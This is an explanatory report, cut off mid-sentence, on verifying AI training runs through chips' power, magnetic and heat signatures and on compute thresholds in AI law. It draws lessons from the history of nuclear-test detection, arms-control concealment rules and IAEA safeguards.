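# Detecting hidden AI training from power use and electromagnetic emissions, and what arms control teaches about it

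## What a training run gives off and what a monitor must decide

Developers train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it until it performs better. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips draw electricity, give off heat and create magnetic fields around their supply cables, all of which vary with the work the chips are doing. Since 2023, researchers have proposed using these signals to check whether a company or state is training undeclared models. The idea borrows from arms control, where inspectors have long checked states' declarations about their nuclear and chemical plants partly by examining what those plants give off.

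These proposals often involve an operator, which runs the chips, and a verifier, which checks that the operator keeps to the agreed rules. The verifier might be a regulator, an international inspectorate or a cloud company watching the customers who rent its machines. A side channel is a physical by-product of a computation that carries information about it. A signature is a pattern in a side channel that is associated with one kind of work.

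### What the chips do

A model consists mostly of a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in grids called matrices. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each turned into a list of numbers. The model multiplies those lists by one matrix after another to produce an output. An accelerator is a processor built for this arithmetic. The most common type, the graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time, fed by fast memory that holds the parameters.

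The same chip can be used for both training and inference. Training changes a model's parameters. Inference uses a finished model to produce output, such as a chatbot's reply, without changing the parameters. A verifier who knows how many accelerators are in a building therefore still does not know whether anyone is training a new model there or only running an existing one.

Training proceeds in repeated steps, each of which Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides into three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and produces outputs. In the backward pass, the chip works back from the error in those outputs to compute gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The optimiser update then uses the gradients to change the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass (Gargiulo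 and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*), so a monitor has to look for the backward pass and the update.

The arithmetic of these phases follows a simple rule. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications where the forward pass needed one. The first gives the gradient for the parameters themselves, and the second gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to do its own share of the work. That makes 4 FLOP. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives from this the usual estimate for a whole run:

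total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Inference takes an estimated 2 FLOP per parameter per token. This figure excludes attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which accounts for a larger share of the computation when texts are very long.

The 2:1 ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass computation is typical but not exact. Epoch AI, a research group, found ratios between 1:1 and 3:1 across several kinds of network. The first layer of a network has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, so its ratio is 1:1, and a network with most of its arithmetic in that layer has a lower overall ratio. Very small batches raise the ratio because the parameter update, which Epoch AI counts as part of the backward pass, takes the same amount of computation whatever the batch size. Modern models have many layers and train on large batches, so their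 ratio is close to 2:1.

With large batches, the update accounts for almost none of the computation in a training step. Epoch AI estimates that Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs about 18 FLOP per parameter. For a batch of a million tokens, the forward and backward passes together need six million FLOP per parameter. But the update still matters a good deal to anyone measuring from outside, because memory speed limits how fast it runs. The chip has to read every parameter from memory, do a little arithmetic on it and write it back, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore expect the update to be quieter than the other two phases.

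Inference has quiet stretches too. A language model first processes the user's prompt, many tokens at once, which can keep the arithmetic units about as busy as a training pass does. It then generates its answer one token at a time, while the chip mostly waits for data from memory. A monitor therefore can't assume that a busy chip is training or that a lull is an optimiser update.

### From arithmetic to power, magnetic field and heat

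A chip computes by switching transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance, the capacity of a circuit to hold electric charge. The standard textbook formula for the power this takes is

P = a × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance of the circuits, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and a the fraction of the capacitance that switches in an average clock cycle. Power rises in proportion to frequency and with the square of voltage, so a 10% increase in voltage alone costs 21% more power. The factor a ties power to the program. When the arithmetic units are multiplying matrices, a large part of the chip switches on every cycle; when they are waiting for memory, much less of it does, and power falls within a fraction of a second. A further share of the power leaks through the transistors whether or not they switch, which is one reason an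 idle chip still draws some.

At a steady voltage, the current a card draws is proportional to its power. A card that takes 600 watts from a 12-volt supply draws 50 amperes. Current in a wire creates a magnetic field proportional to the current. Five centimetres from a single wire carrying 50 amperes, the field is about 200 microtesla, roughly four times that of the Earth. In practice, the return current runs through a neighbouring wire in the opposite direction and cancels most of the field a short distance away. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped their probe around the positive supply wires alone, and measured the whole card's current without using its software.

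Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat. Metal and cooling water warm and cool slowly, so heat smooths out the quick changes in power between phases of a training step. Heat is more useful for estimating how much power a building uses over hours or days.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer trying to conceal training cannot avoid its extra energy use by rewriting the software. The backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so it switches more transistors and uses more energy. The argument is sound, but it concerns the energy spent on each token of training data, and a verifier with a power meter cannot count tokens. A chip serving chatbot users at full load, or running a weather simulation, may draw as much power as one in training. To tell them apart, the verifier needs the pattern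 of power use over time or independent knowledge of how much work the chip did.

### Four questions for a monitor

"Detecting hidden training" can mean several different tasks, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another. A verifier may want to know:

- whether there is a computing site that the operator or state should have declared and did not;
- whether a particular chip, at a site the verifier already knows, is training;
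- how much computation a training run has used in total;
- whether the work at a site matches the declaration, meaning the operator's own statement of what the site contains and does.

A verifier looking for an undeclared site has no sensor inside the building and must rely on what is visible from outside, such as the large electricity supply that a big run needs. Deciding whether a known chip is training takes a sensor on or near the chip, and a few seconds of recording may be enough. But detecting training reveals little about the size of the run, because a student adapting a small model for an afternoon and a company halfway through the largest run in the world are both training.

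EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, calculates the total computation of a training run as the number of chips, times the speed each actually achieves, times the duration. If 10,000 accelerators each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second (a round figure for illustration), together they perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 290. To measure that total from outside, a verifier has to track every chip for the whole run, including any that the operator placed at another site or rented from another company. The verifier must also estimate how much computation the chips perform per unit of energy, which varies with the type of chip and the precision of the numbers the program uses. If that estimate is 20% off, the total is 20% off too, which matters a great deal for a run close to a limit but hardly at all for one far above it.

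Checking work against a declaration is in some ways easier, because the operator has already said what the work is. If a site declares only inference, any training there is a breach, whatever its size. If it declares a training run of a certain length on a certain number of chips, the verifier can check whether the recorded power is consistent with that. Training itself is not a breach in this case, so even a detector that recognised it perfectly would not show whether the run matched the declaration.

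### Where the law draws its lines

Laws that single out the most powerful models set their thresholds on total training computation, which is the hardest quantity to infer from sensor readings. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than presumed. If the Commission disagrees, the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. By the formula above, a model with 200 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion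 tokens.

The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources and energy used, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation is similar to an arms-control declaration, and someone could compare it with independent measurements.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Whether 10^25 is still the right threshold is disputed. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. In May, the Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* listed the threshold as "currently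 under review". The legislature amended the Act in July but left the threshold, which is in Article 51, unchanged. The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56. The Commission can still change the threshold without a new law, and must do so when technical progress requires it.

In the United States the best-known threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government, along with their security practices. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. California uses the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including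 later fine-tuning, and requires developers of these models to report serious safety incidents to the state.

Under all three rules, the authorities learn the size of a training run from the company that carried it out. That is tolerable while companies have little reason to lie and courts can punish those that do. A treaty between rival states could not rely on either condition, which is why interest in physical measurement comes mainly from people thinking about international agreements.

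### Why most alarms can be false

Any detector can miss forbidden activity or raise an alarm over permitted activity. The detection rate is the share of forbidden activity that sets off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that does. An inspector most wants to know the chance that a given alarm is genuine, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, meaning how common violations are.

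Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which uses the readings that chips report about themselves, recognised 98.90% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a verifier applies it to 10,000 accelerators at sites that declare only inference, and ten of them are secretly running training. The detector will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 306 of the other 9,990. Ten of the roughly 316 alarms, or about 3%, will then be real.

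Even if the detector works as well in the field as in the laboratory, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many chips are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, more than 97% of alarms were correct because training made up a large share of the recordings. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips were training, 78% of alarms would be correct. If only ten were training, the false-alarm rate would have to be about thirty times lower, at about 0.1%, for half the alarms to be correct.

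A verifier can demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more violations. Rahman and Tajdari made their detector adjustable for this reason. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would, because false alarms would annoy the company's customers. Another remedy is to measure twice and act only if both readings indicate training. If the errors were independent, this would cut the 306 false alarms to about nine and lose almost none of the true alarms. But the errors often won't be independent, because a lawful program that resembles training one day will probably resemble it the next.

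## Watching nuclear weapons from a distance, 1949 to today

The first American system for detecting foreign nuclear tests raised 111 alarms over natural events, such as earthquakes, before it detected a test. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. The 112th alarm came on 3 September, after a US weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that caught dust from the air. Technicians ran a Geiger counter over the filters and found traces of radioactivity.

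Burr (2009) published declassified documents that show how officials investigated the alarm. The Air Force sent up more planes, and British crews sampled the same mass of air as it passed north of Scotland. The US Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April, and its chemists found debris in that too. A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into lighter radioactive ones, which decay at different known rates, so the mixture left in a sample shows roughly how old the debris is. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory judged that most of the radioactivity came from material probably no more than a month old. Air Force analysts concluded that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by uranium, and meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts still gave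 mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The Air Force could tolerate 111 false alarms because it could check each one by other means, and because fresh debris from split atoms is very hard to mistake for anything natural. Analysts found nothing useful in their sound recordings in 1949, but when they later reexamined them, they found weak signals at two stations, which helped them determine the time, place and size of the explosion.

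### Underground tests and the inspection dispute

Air filters can detect a nuclear test only if its debris reaches the air. In September 1957 the United States set off a small bomb, code-named RAINIER, under the Nevada desert, and the rock held in all the radioactive material. The bomb's yield, or the energy it released, was 1.7 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT. After RAINIER, anyone watching for underground tests had to rely on seismic waves, but about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as RAINIER's.

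In July 1958, American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva to study whether anyone could police a test ban. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, reconstruct what this Conference of Experts knew and how wrong it was. The delegates agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air and the sea, but they had data from only one underground nuclear test.

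They also had only one accepted way of telling a test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upwards at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. The method fails when background noise hides the first movement, as it often does for small events. Western delegates also feared that a state could tamper with the records of stations run by its own staff.

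The number of stations needed depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was meant to identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to check the other 10% on site. The Soviet side expected about 20 of these a year and the American side about 100. The delegates could not agree on who would decide whether to inspect. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to vote on each case, with a veto for every member.

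The agreement was in trouble within five months. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that, in light of new tests in Nevada, the proposed system would reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was close to zero.

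Several separate estimates had gone wrong, all in the pessimistic direction. Romney put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more at about 20,000 a year worldwide; the later figure is about 7,500. He also underrated what a dense network of stations could pick up. And he apparently converted magnitude into yield with the formula

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. By this formula, magnitude 4.75 means about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the Nevada site gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which makes the same magnitude about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site, where the rock carries seismic waves better, the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, and magnitude 4.75 meant only 2.5 kilotons. The reading on the instrument is the same in all three cases, but the yields differ by a factor of nearly eight. A seismologist who wanted to know how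 large a Soviet explosion had been needed a formula fitted to that particular site.

Politicians meanwhile argued over the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three that August but withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in spies. By February 1963 it was hinting at two or three again, and the United States had come down to seven.

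President Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, thought the gap could be closed. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote places with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union and ask for two more limited to the Kuriles, which he thought would deter cheating almost as well as five that could go anywhere. He was also willing to give up the automatic seismic stations that the United States wanted on Soviet soil, because they added little to what American sensors elsewhere could already detect.

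The two sides did not agree on a number of inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Wiesner memorandum supports this, since officials were discussing five or six as a fallback without any new seismic data. The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

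Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years, about one a week. They also find that by the late 1960s seismologists had met the standard the United States had demanded in 1963. The technical obstacle to a ban had lasted only a few years, but political agreement took much longer. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated from 1977 to 1980 without concluding a treaty, and a text was not ready until 1996.

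### How seismologists tell an explosion from an earthquake

The negotiators of 1958 to 1963 looked almost entirely at the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Slower waves travel along the surface. Comparing the two kinds of wave turned out to be far more informative than the direction of the first movement.

Seismologists calculate separate magnitudes from body waves and surface waves. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P-wave, which shakes the ground about once a second. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes from waves that take about 20 seconds per cycle. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in ground movement.

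An underground explosion pushes on a small volume of rock for a fraction of a second, which makes strong quick waves and comparatively weak slow ones. An earthquake of similar strength comes from a larger area of rock slipping over a longer time, and it puts more of its energy into the slow waves. A shallow earthquake with an mb of 5 might have an Ms close to 5, whereas an explosion with the same mb would typically have an Ms nearer 4. On a chart of one magnitude against the other, explosions and earthquakes form two bands with a gap between them.

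The bands are clearest for large events. A small event's surface waves are lost in the background noise, leaving a seismologist with only one of the two numbers. A deep earthquake also makes weak surface waves, but its depth rules out a bomb because nobody can drill that far. The position of the bands also depends on the site. North Korea's first two tests, in 2006 and 2009, made stronger surface waves than expected and fell uncomfortably close to the earthquake band. Specialists afterward redrew the dividing line.

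For small events near a station, seismologists compare P-waves with shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side. Explosions tend to produce weaker shear waves than earthquakes do. A third technique uses a computer to search new data for faint copies of old recordings. This works because two events at nearly the same spot leave nearly the same trace at a given station. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the technique lowers the smallest signal a network can find by about a factor of ten. It works best where a past event has left a good recording, so it helps at old test sites but not at new ones.

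### The test-ban treaty's network

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System, run from Vienna by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its state at the end of that year:

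| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | waves through the ground, sent to Vienna continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | the same, sent when Vienna asks for it | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | very low-pitched sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, xenon gas | 80 | 73 |

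The different sensors make up for one another's weaknesses. Seismic stations cover underground explosions, hydroacoustic stations the oceans and infrasound stations the atmosphere. Together, they let analysts quickly work out where and when something exploded, but not prove that it was nuclear, because a large enough pile of ordinary explosives makes similar waves. Radioactive particles and gases can provide that proof, but they arrive days or weeks later, if they escape at all, and by then the wind has made their source harder to locate. So analysts use the waves to find the time and place, then run weather models to check whether air from there could have carried the radioactivity to the station that detected it.

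The CTBTO's monitoring network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). That is about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

Seismic stations detected each of North Korea's six nuclear tests within minutes, and for the 2009 and 2013 tests the CTBTO sent its member states a first automatic estimate of location and size within about two hours. The first test, in October 2006, was so weak that US intelligence put its yield below one kiloton. The sixth, in September 2017, had a magnitude of about 6.1, and most estimates of its yield lie between 100 and 250 kilotons. The range is wide because of a problem that dates from 1959. Outsiders have no independently measured yield from the North Korean site with which to calibrate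 the formula that converts magnitude to yield.

Radioactive evidence was much slower and less dependable. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, picked up xenon that analysts traced to North Korea using weather models. After the larger 2009 test, no station found anything. After the February 2013 test, the gas took 55 days to turn up in Japan. The mixture of two forms of xenon matched an explosion at about the right date, but after so long analysts could not tell from it whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium, something the Air Force had worked out within weeks for the 1949 Soviet test.

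### Xenon from hospitals' suppliers

Xenon is the best evidence of an underground test because the gas reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep up through cracks while the rock traps other debris. But lawful industry releases xenon too. Hospitals worldwide use technetium-99m for medical scans. Manufacturers get it from molybdenum-99, which they commonly make by putting pieces of uranium in a reactor for several days, then dissolving them to extract the molybdenum. Dissolving the uranium frees the xenon inside it, and some of the gas escapes through the chimney.

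Nuclear power stations also leak a little xenon, but the largest isotope plants have released more in a day than a typical power reactor does in a year. Xenon from isotope plants is also harder to tell apart from a bomb's. Analysts compare the proportions of four radioactive forms of the gas, which decay at different speeds. Fuel stays in a power reactor for years, so the longer-lived forms build up and give the gas a recognisable mixture. Isotope plants process uranium that has spent only a few days in a reactor, so those forms have had less time to build up and the mixture is much more like that of an explosion.

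A more sensitive detector also picks up more of the lawful xenon, so the way to deal with this background is to understand it better. The CTBTO has been measuring it since 2008 with European Union funding, and in 2025 it was running three transportable xenon detectors in Japan for this purpose. Several isotope producers have also promised to work towards lower emissions, and some share their chimney readings so that analysts can subtract the known releases from what a station detects. No treaty requires them to do so.

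### The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, recorded two flashes of light in quick succession from somewhere in the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in air also produces a double flash, because the shock wave in front of the fireball briefly blocks its light before the fireball shines through again for longer. Vela satellites had already recorded dozens of double flashes from known tests.

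Aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. A White House panel of scientists, led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. Its main reason was that two light sensors on the satellite had measured different relative strengths for the second flash, as they might if the light had come from something close by, such as debris knocked off the satellite by a tiny meteoroid. Scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, partly because of underwater sound recorded at about the right time, and many intelligence analysts thought the signal came from a bomb. President Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested one.

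Carter had strong reasons not to want a firm answer. The most likely suspects were Israel, an ally, and South Africa, whose nuclear programme Washington was trying to restrain. A confirmed test could have set off sanctions under US law. A test that nobody could attribute would also have embarrassed an administration asking the Senate to trust its ability to verify a new arms treaty. The ambiguity allowed the government to do nothing, and the United States has never officially attributed the flash to anyone. The panel may have reasoned honestly, but it is hard for outsiders to tell scientific caution from political convenience when one interpretation of an ambiguous signal would be politically damaging.

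### The dispute over June 2020

A similar argument began in 2026, but this time the accusation came first. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by "decoupling". Decoupling means setting off an underground test in a large cavity to weaken its seismic waves.

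Floyd said the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on that date, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that China's ambassador in Vienna used the statement to reject the charge. On 17 February another US official put the alleged test at 9:18 GMT, with a magnitude of 2.75. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

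The two statements are consistent, though each side could cite one of them in its support. The network identifies explosions of 500 tonnes or more, so it cannot rule out a smaller one, and a faint tremor at the right moment doesn't prove that one took place. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, an independent Norwegian seismological institute, found strong P-waves compared with shear waves, which fits an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same when the data come mostly from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite pictures inconclusive too.

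Kitov reanalysed data from 21 to 23 June 2020 by comparing new signals with old recordings, and found 30 events in the wider region. The CTBTO's published bulletin contained only one of them. Most of the 30 occurred during the same part of the day, which suggests mining and other industry. The events were detected automatically and still need an analyst's review. Even so, anyone who lowers the detection threshold to look for very small tests will also find many quarry blasts.

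The treaty would let inspectors visit the site in such cases and look for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and other traces. But it enters into force only when all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not. Until they do, inspectors have no legal power to carry out an inspection. Ratifications by other states cannot change this, although the total had reached 179 by September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia, with planted evidence and a team playing the inspected state, as Floyd told Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

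The governments have since looked for other approaches. In September the United States set off conventional explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). In October CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two governments had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China first raised.

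### The rule against concealment

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for nuclear missiles. Each side would check on the other without inspectors, using its "national technical means", a deliberately vague phrase for satellites, radars, listening posts and other remote sensors.

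Two promises in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, repeated in the interim agreement, made this workable. Each side agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means, for instance by blinding or attacking a satellite, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The ban on concealment exempted existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep doing so.

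The two sides disagreed almost at once over what counted as "deliberate" concealment. In the 1970s American crews put large shelters over missile silos they were refurbishing, to keep out the weather. The Soviet Union complained that its satellites could not see the work underneath. The United States denied any breach, but in 1977 it made the shelters smaller. The two sides settled the complaint through a commission that handled such matters in private, so neither had to admit fault.

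Missile telemetry was harder. During a test flight, a missile sends its engineers radio readings, such as its acceleration and how fast it burns fuel. The other side can listen in and work out roughly how heavy a load the missile carries and how many warheads it can release. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of this data. The next treaty, SALT II (1979), allowed encryption in general but forbade using it to withhold data "whenever such denial impedes verification".

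The SALT II rule on encryption did not settle who would judge whether verification had suffered. Soviet officials asked which readings the Americans needed, but the Americans would not say, because the answer would have shown what their listening posts could and could not pick up. The Senate never approved the treaty, although both sides said they would respect its limits. In 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the encryption rule, which Moscow denied. The two governments had little chance of settling the question because the rule depended on how encryption affected the other side's secret equipment.

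The START treaty of 1991 replaced this with a simpler rule. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile tests unencrypted, with a few narrow exceptions, and hand over recordings of the data and the information needed to interpret them. Neither side had to reveal how well it could intercept the other's signals, because it received the data anyway. START expired in December 2009. New START, which took effect in February 2011, required less telemetry. The two countries exchanged it for an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. The treaty limited deployed warheads and launchers, which inspectors could count directly, so the negotiators needed telemetry less.

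Even that exchange has ended. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own telemetry from June of that year. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the legal basis for exchanging telemetry and both countries' promises under it not to interfere with each other's sensors or hide from them. DiNanno made his accusation against China the next day. He conceded that the treaty's data exchanges and inspections had provided some verification, but argued that a pact with Russia alone no longer made sense while China's arsenal was growing without limits.

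These seventy-seven years offer lessons for verifying AI training from a distance. Sensors gave governments timely and convincing evidence of large explosions. Governments still argued about small ones, because lawful activity looks much the same and only a visit could settle the question. Analysts did best when they had recordings from the site and a second, unrelated kind of evidence. The rules on concealment worked better when they specified exactly what each side had to hand over. Governments also need to decide in advance how to respond to an ambiguous signal, because agreeing will be very hard once they have a suspect in mind.

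## Checking declared nuclear and chemical plants, 1970 to today

Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970. These states must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. This system is known as safeguards. Inspectors start with a written statement of what should be in the building, unlike seismologists monitoring for a secret bomb test, who don't know where or when to expect one.

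### Accounting for nuclear material

An inspector checks a plant's nuclear material much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. For each part of the plant and each period, the inspector calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Fuel at a power station comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count, so the difference between the records and the count should be exactly zero. Plants that dissolve, mix or grind the material almost never get zero, because every weighing has a small error and some material, called hold-up, sticks to pipes and filters. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan. Nobody had stolen it, but inspectors could not measure it accurately until the operator cleaned the equipment.

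Small percentage errors matter at large plants. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A standard error of 1% of that amount in the yearly balance would be 80 kg. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 95% chance of noticing a loss could then rely on the balance only for losses of about 260 kg (3.3 standard errors) or more.

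The IAEA wants to detect far smaller losses. Its unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's glossary defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The figure allows for material lost during manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming that everything else is ready. Inspectors have traditionally set their detection deadlines with those times in mind:

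| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in oxides and other pure compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

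Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched when it reaches 20% or more. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so at 60% enrichment it weighs about 42 kg.

A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that these thresholds should be about eight times smaller for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which would put plutonium at 1 kg. The deadlines are also a problem, because a state that already has either material as metal could finish its bomb parts before the next monthly inspection.

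Inspectors cannot remeasure everything every month, so they rely on seals and cameras between measurements. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera in a tamper-proof case records who enters a storage area. As long as both stay in place and working, inspectors can still rely on an old measurement of the contents. They call this continuity of knowledge. If it is lost, they have to measure the material again, and they may never learn what happened during the gap.

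### Iraq, 1991

Iraq was an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the declared buildings and found the declared material in place. In other buildings at the same centre, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

The programme was discovered only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June a team photographed trucks carrying large equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads. The trucks held parts of calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with powerful magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them as too inefficient,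 so few people had been looking for them. Dust from Tuwaitha also contained uranium that no declared activity could explain. In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment work.

The IAEA had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and its accounts of the declared material indicated that it was. It had done little to check whether the declaration was complete, which even an accurate count of known material cannot show.

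### North Korea, 1992

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it obtained about 90 grams from a few damaged fuel rods. Starting in May, inspectors visited the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where they wiped surfaces around the equipment and took samples of the waste.

Plutonium contains a natural clock. One of its forms, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none, and the amount then grows at a known rate. Ignoring the slow decay of americium itself, the time since separation is

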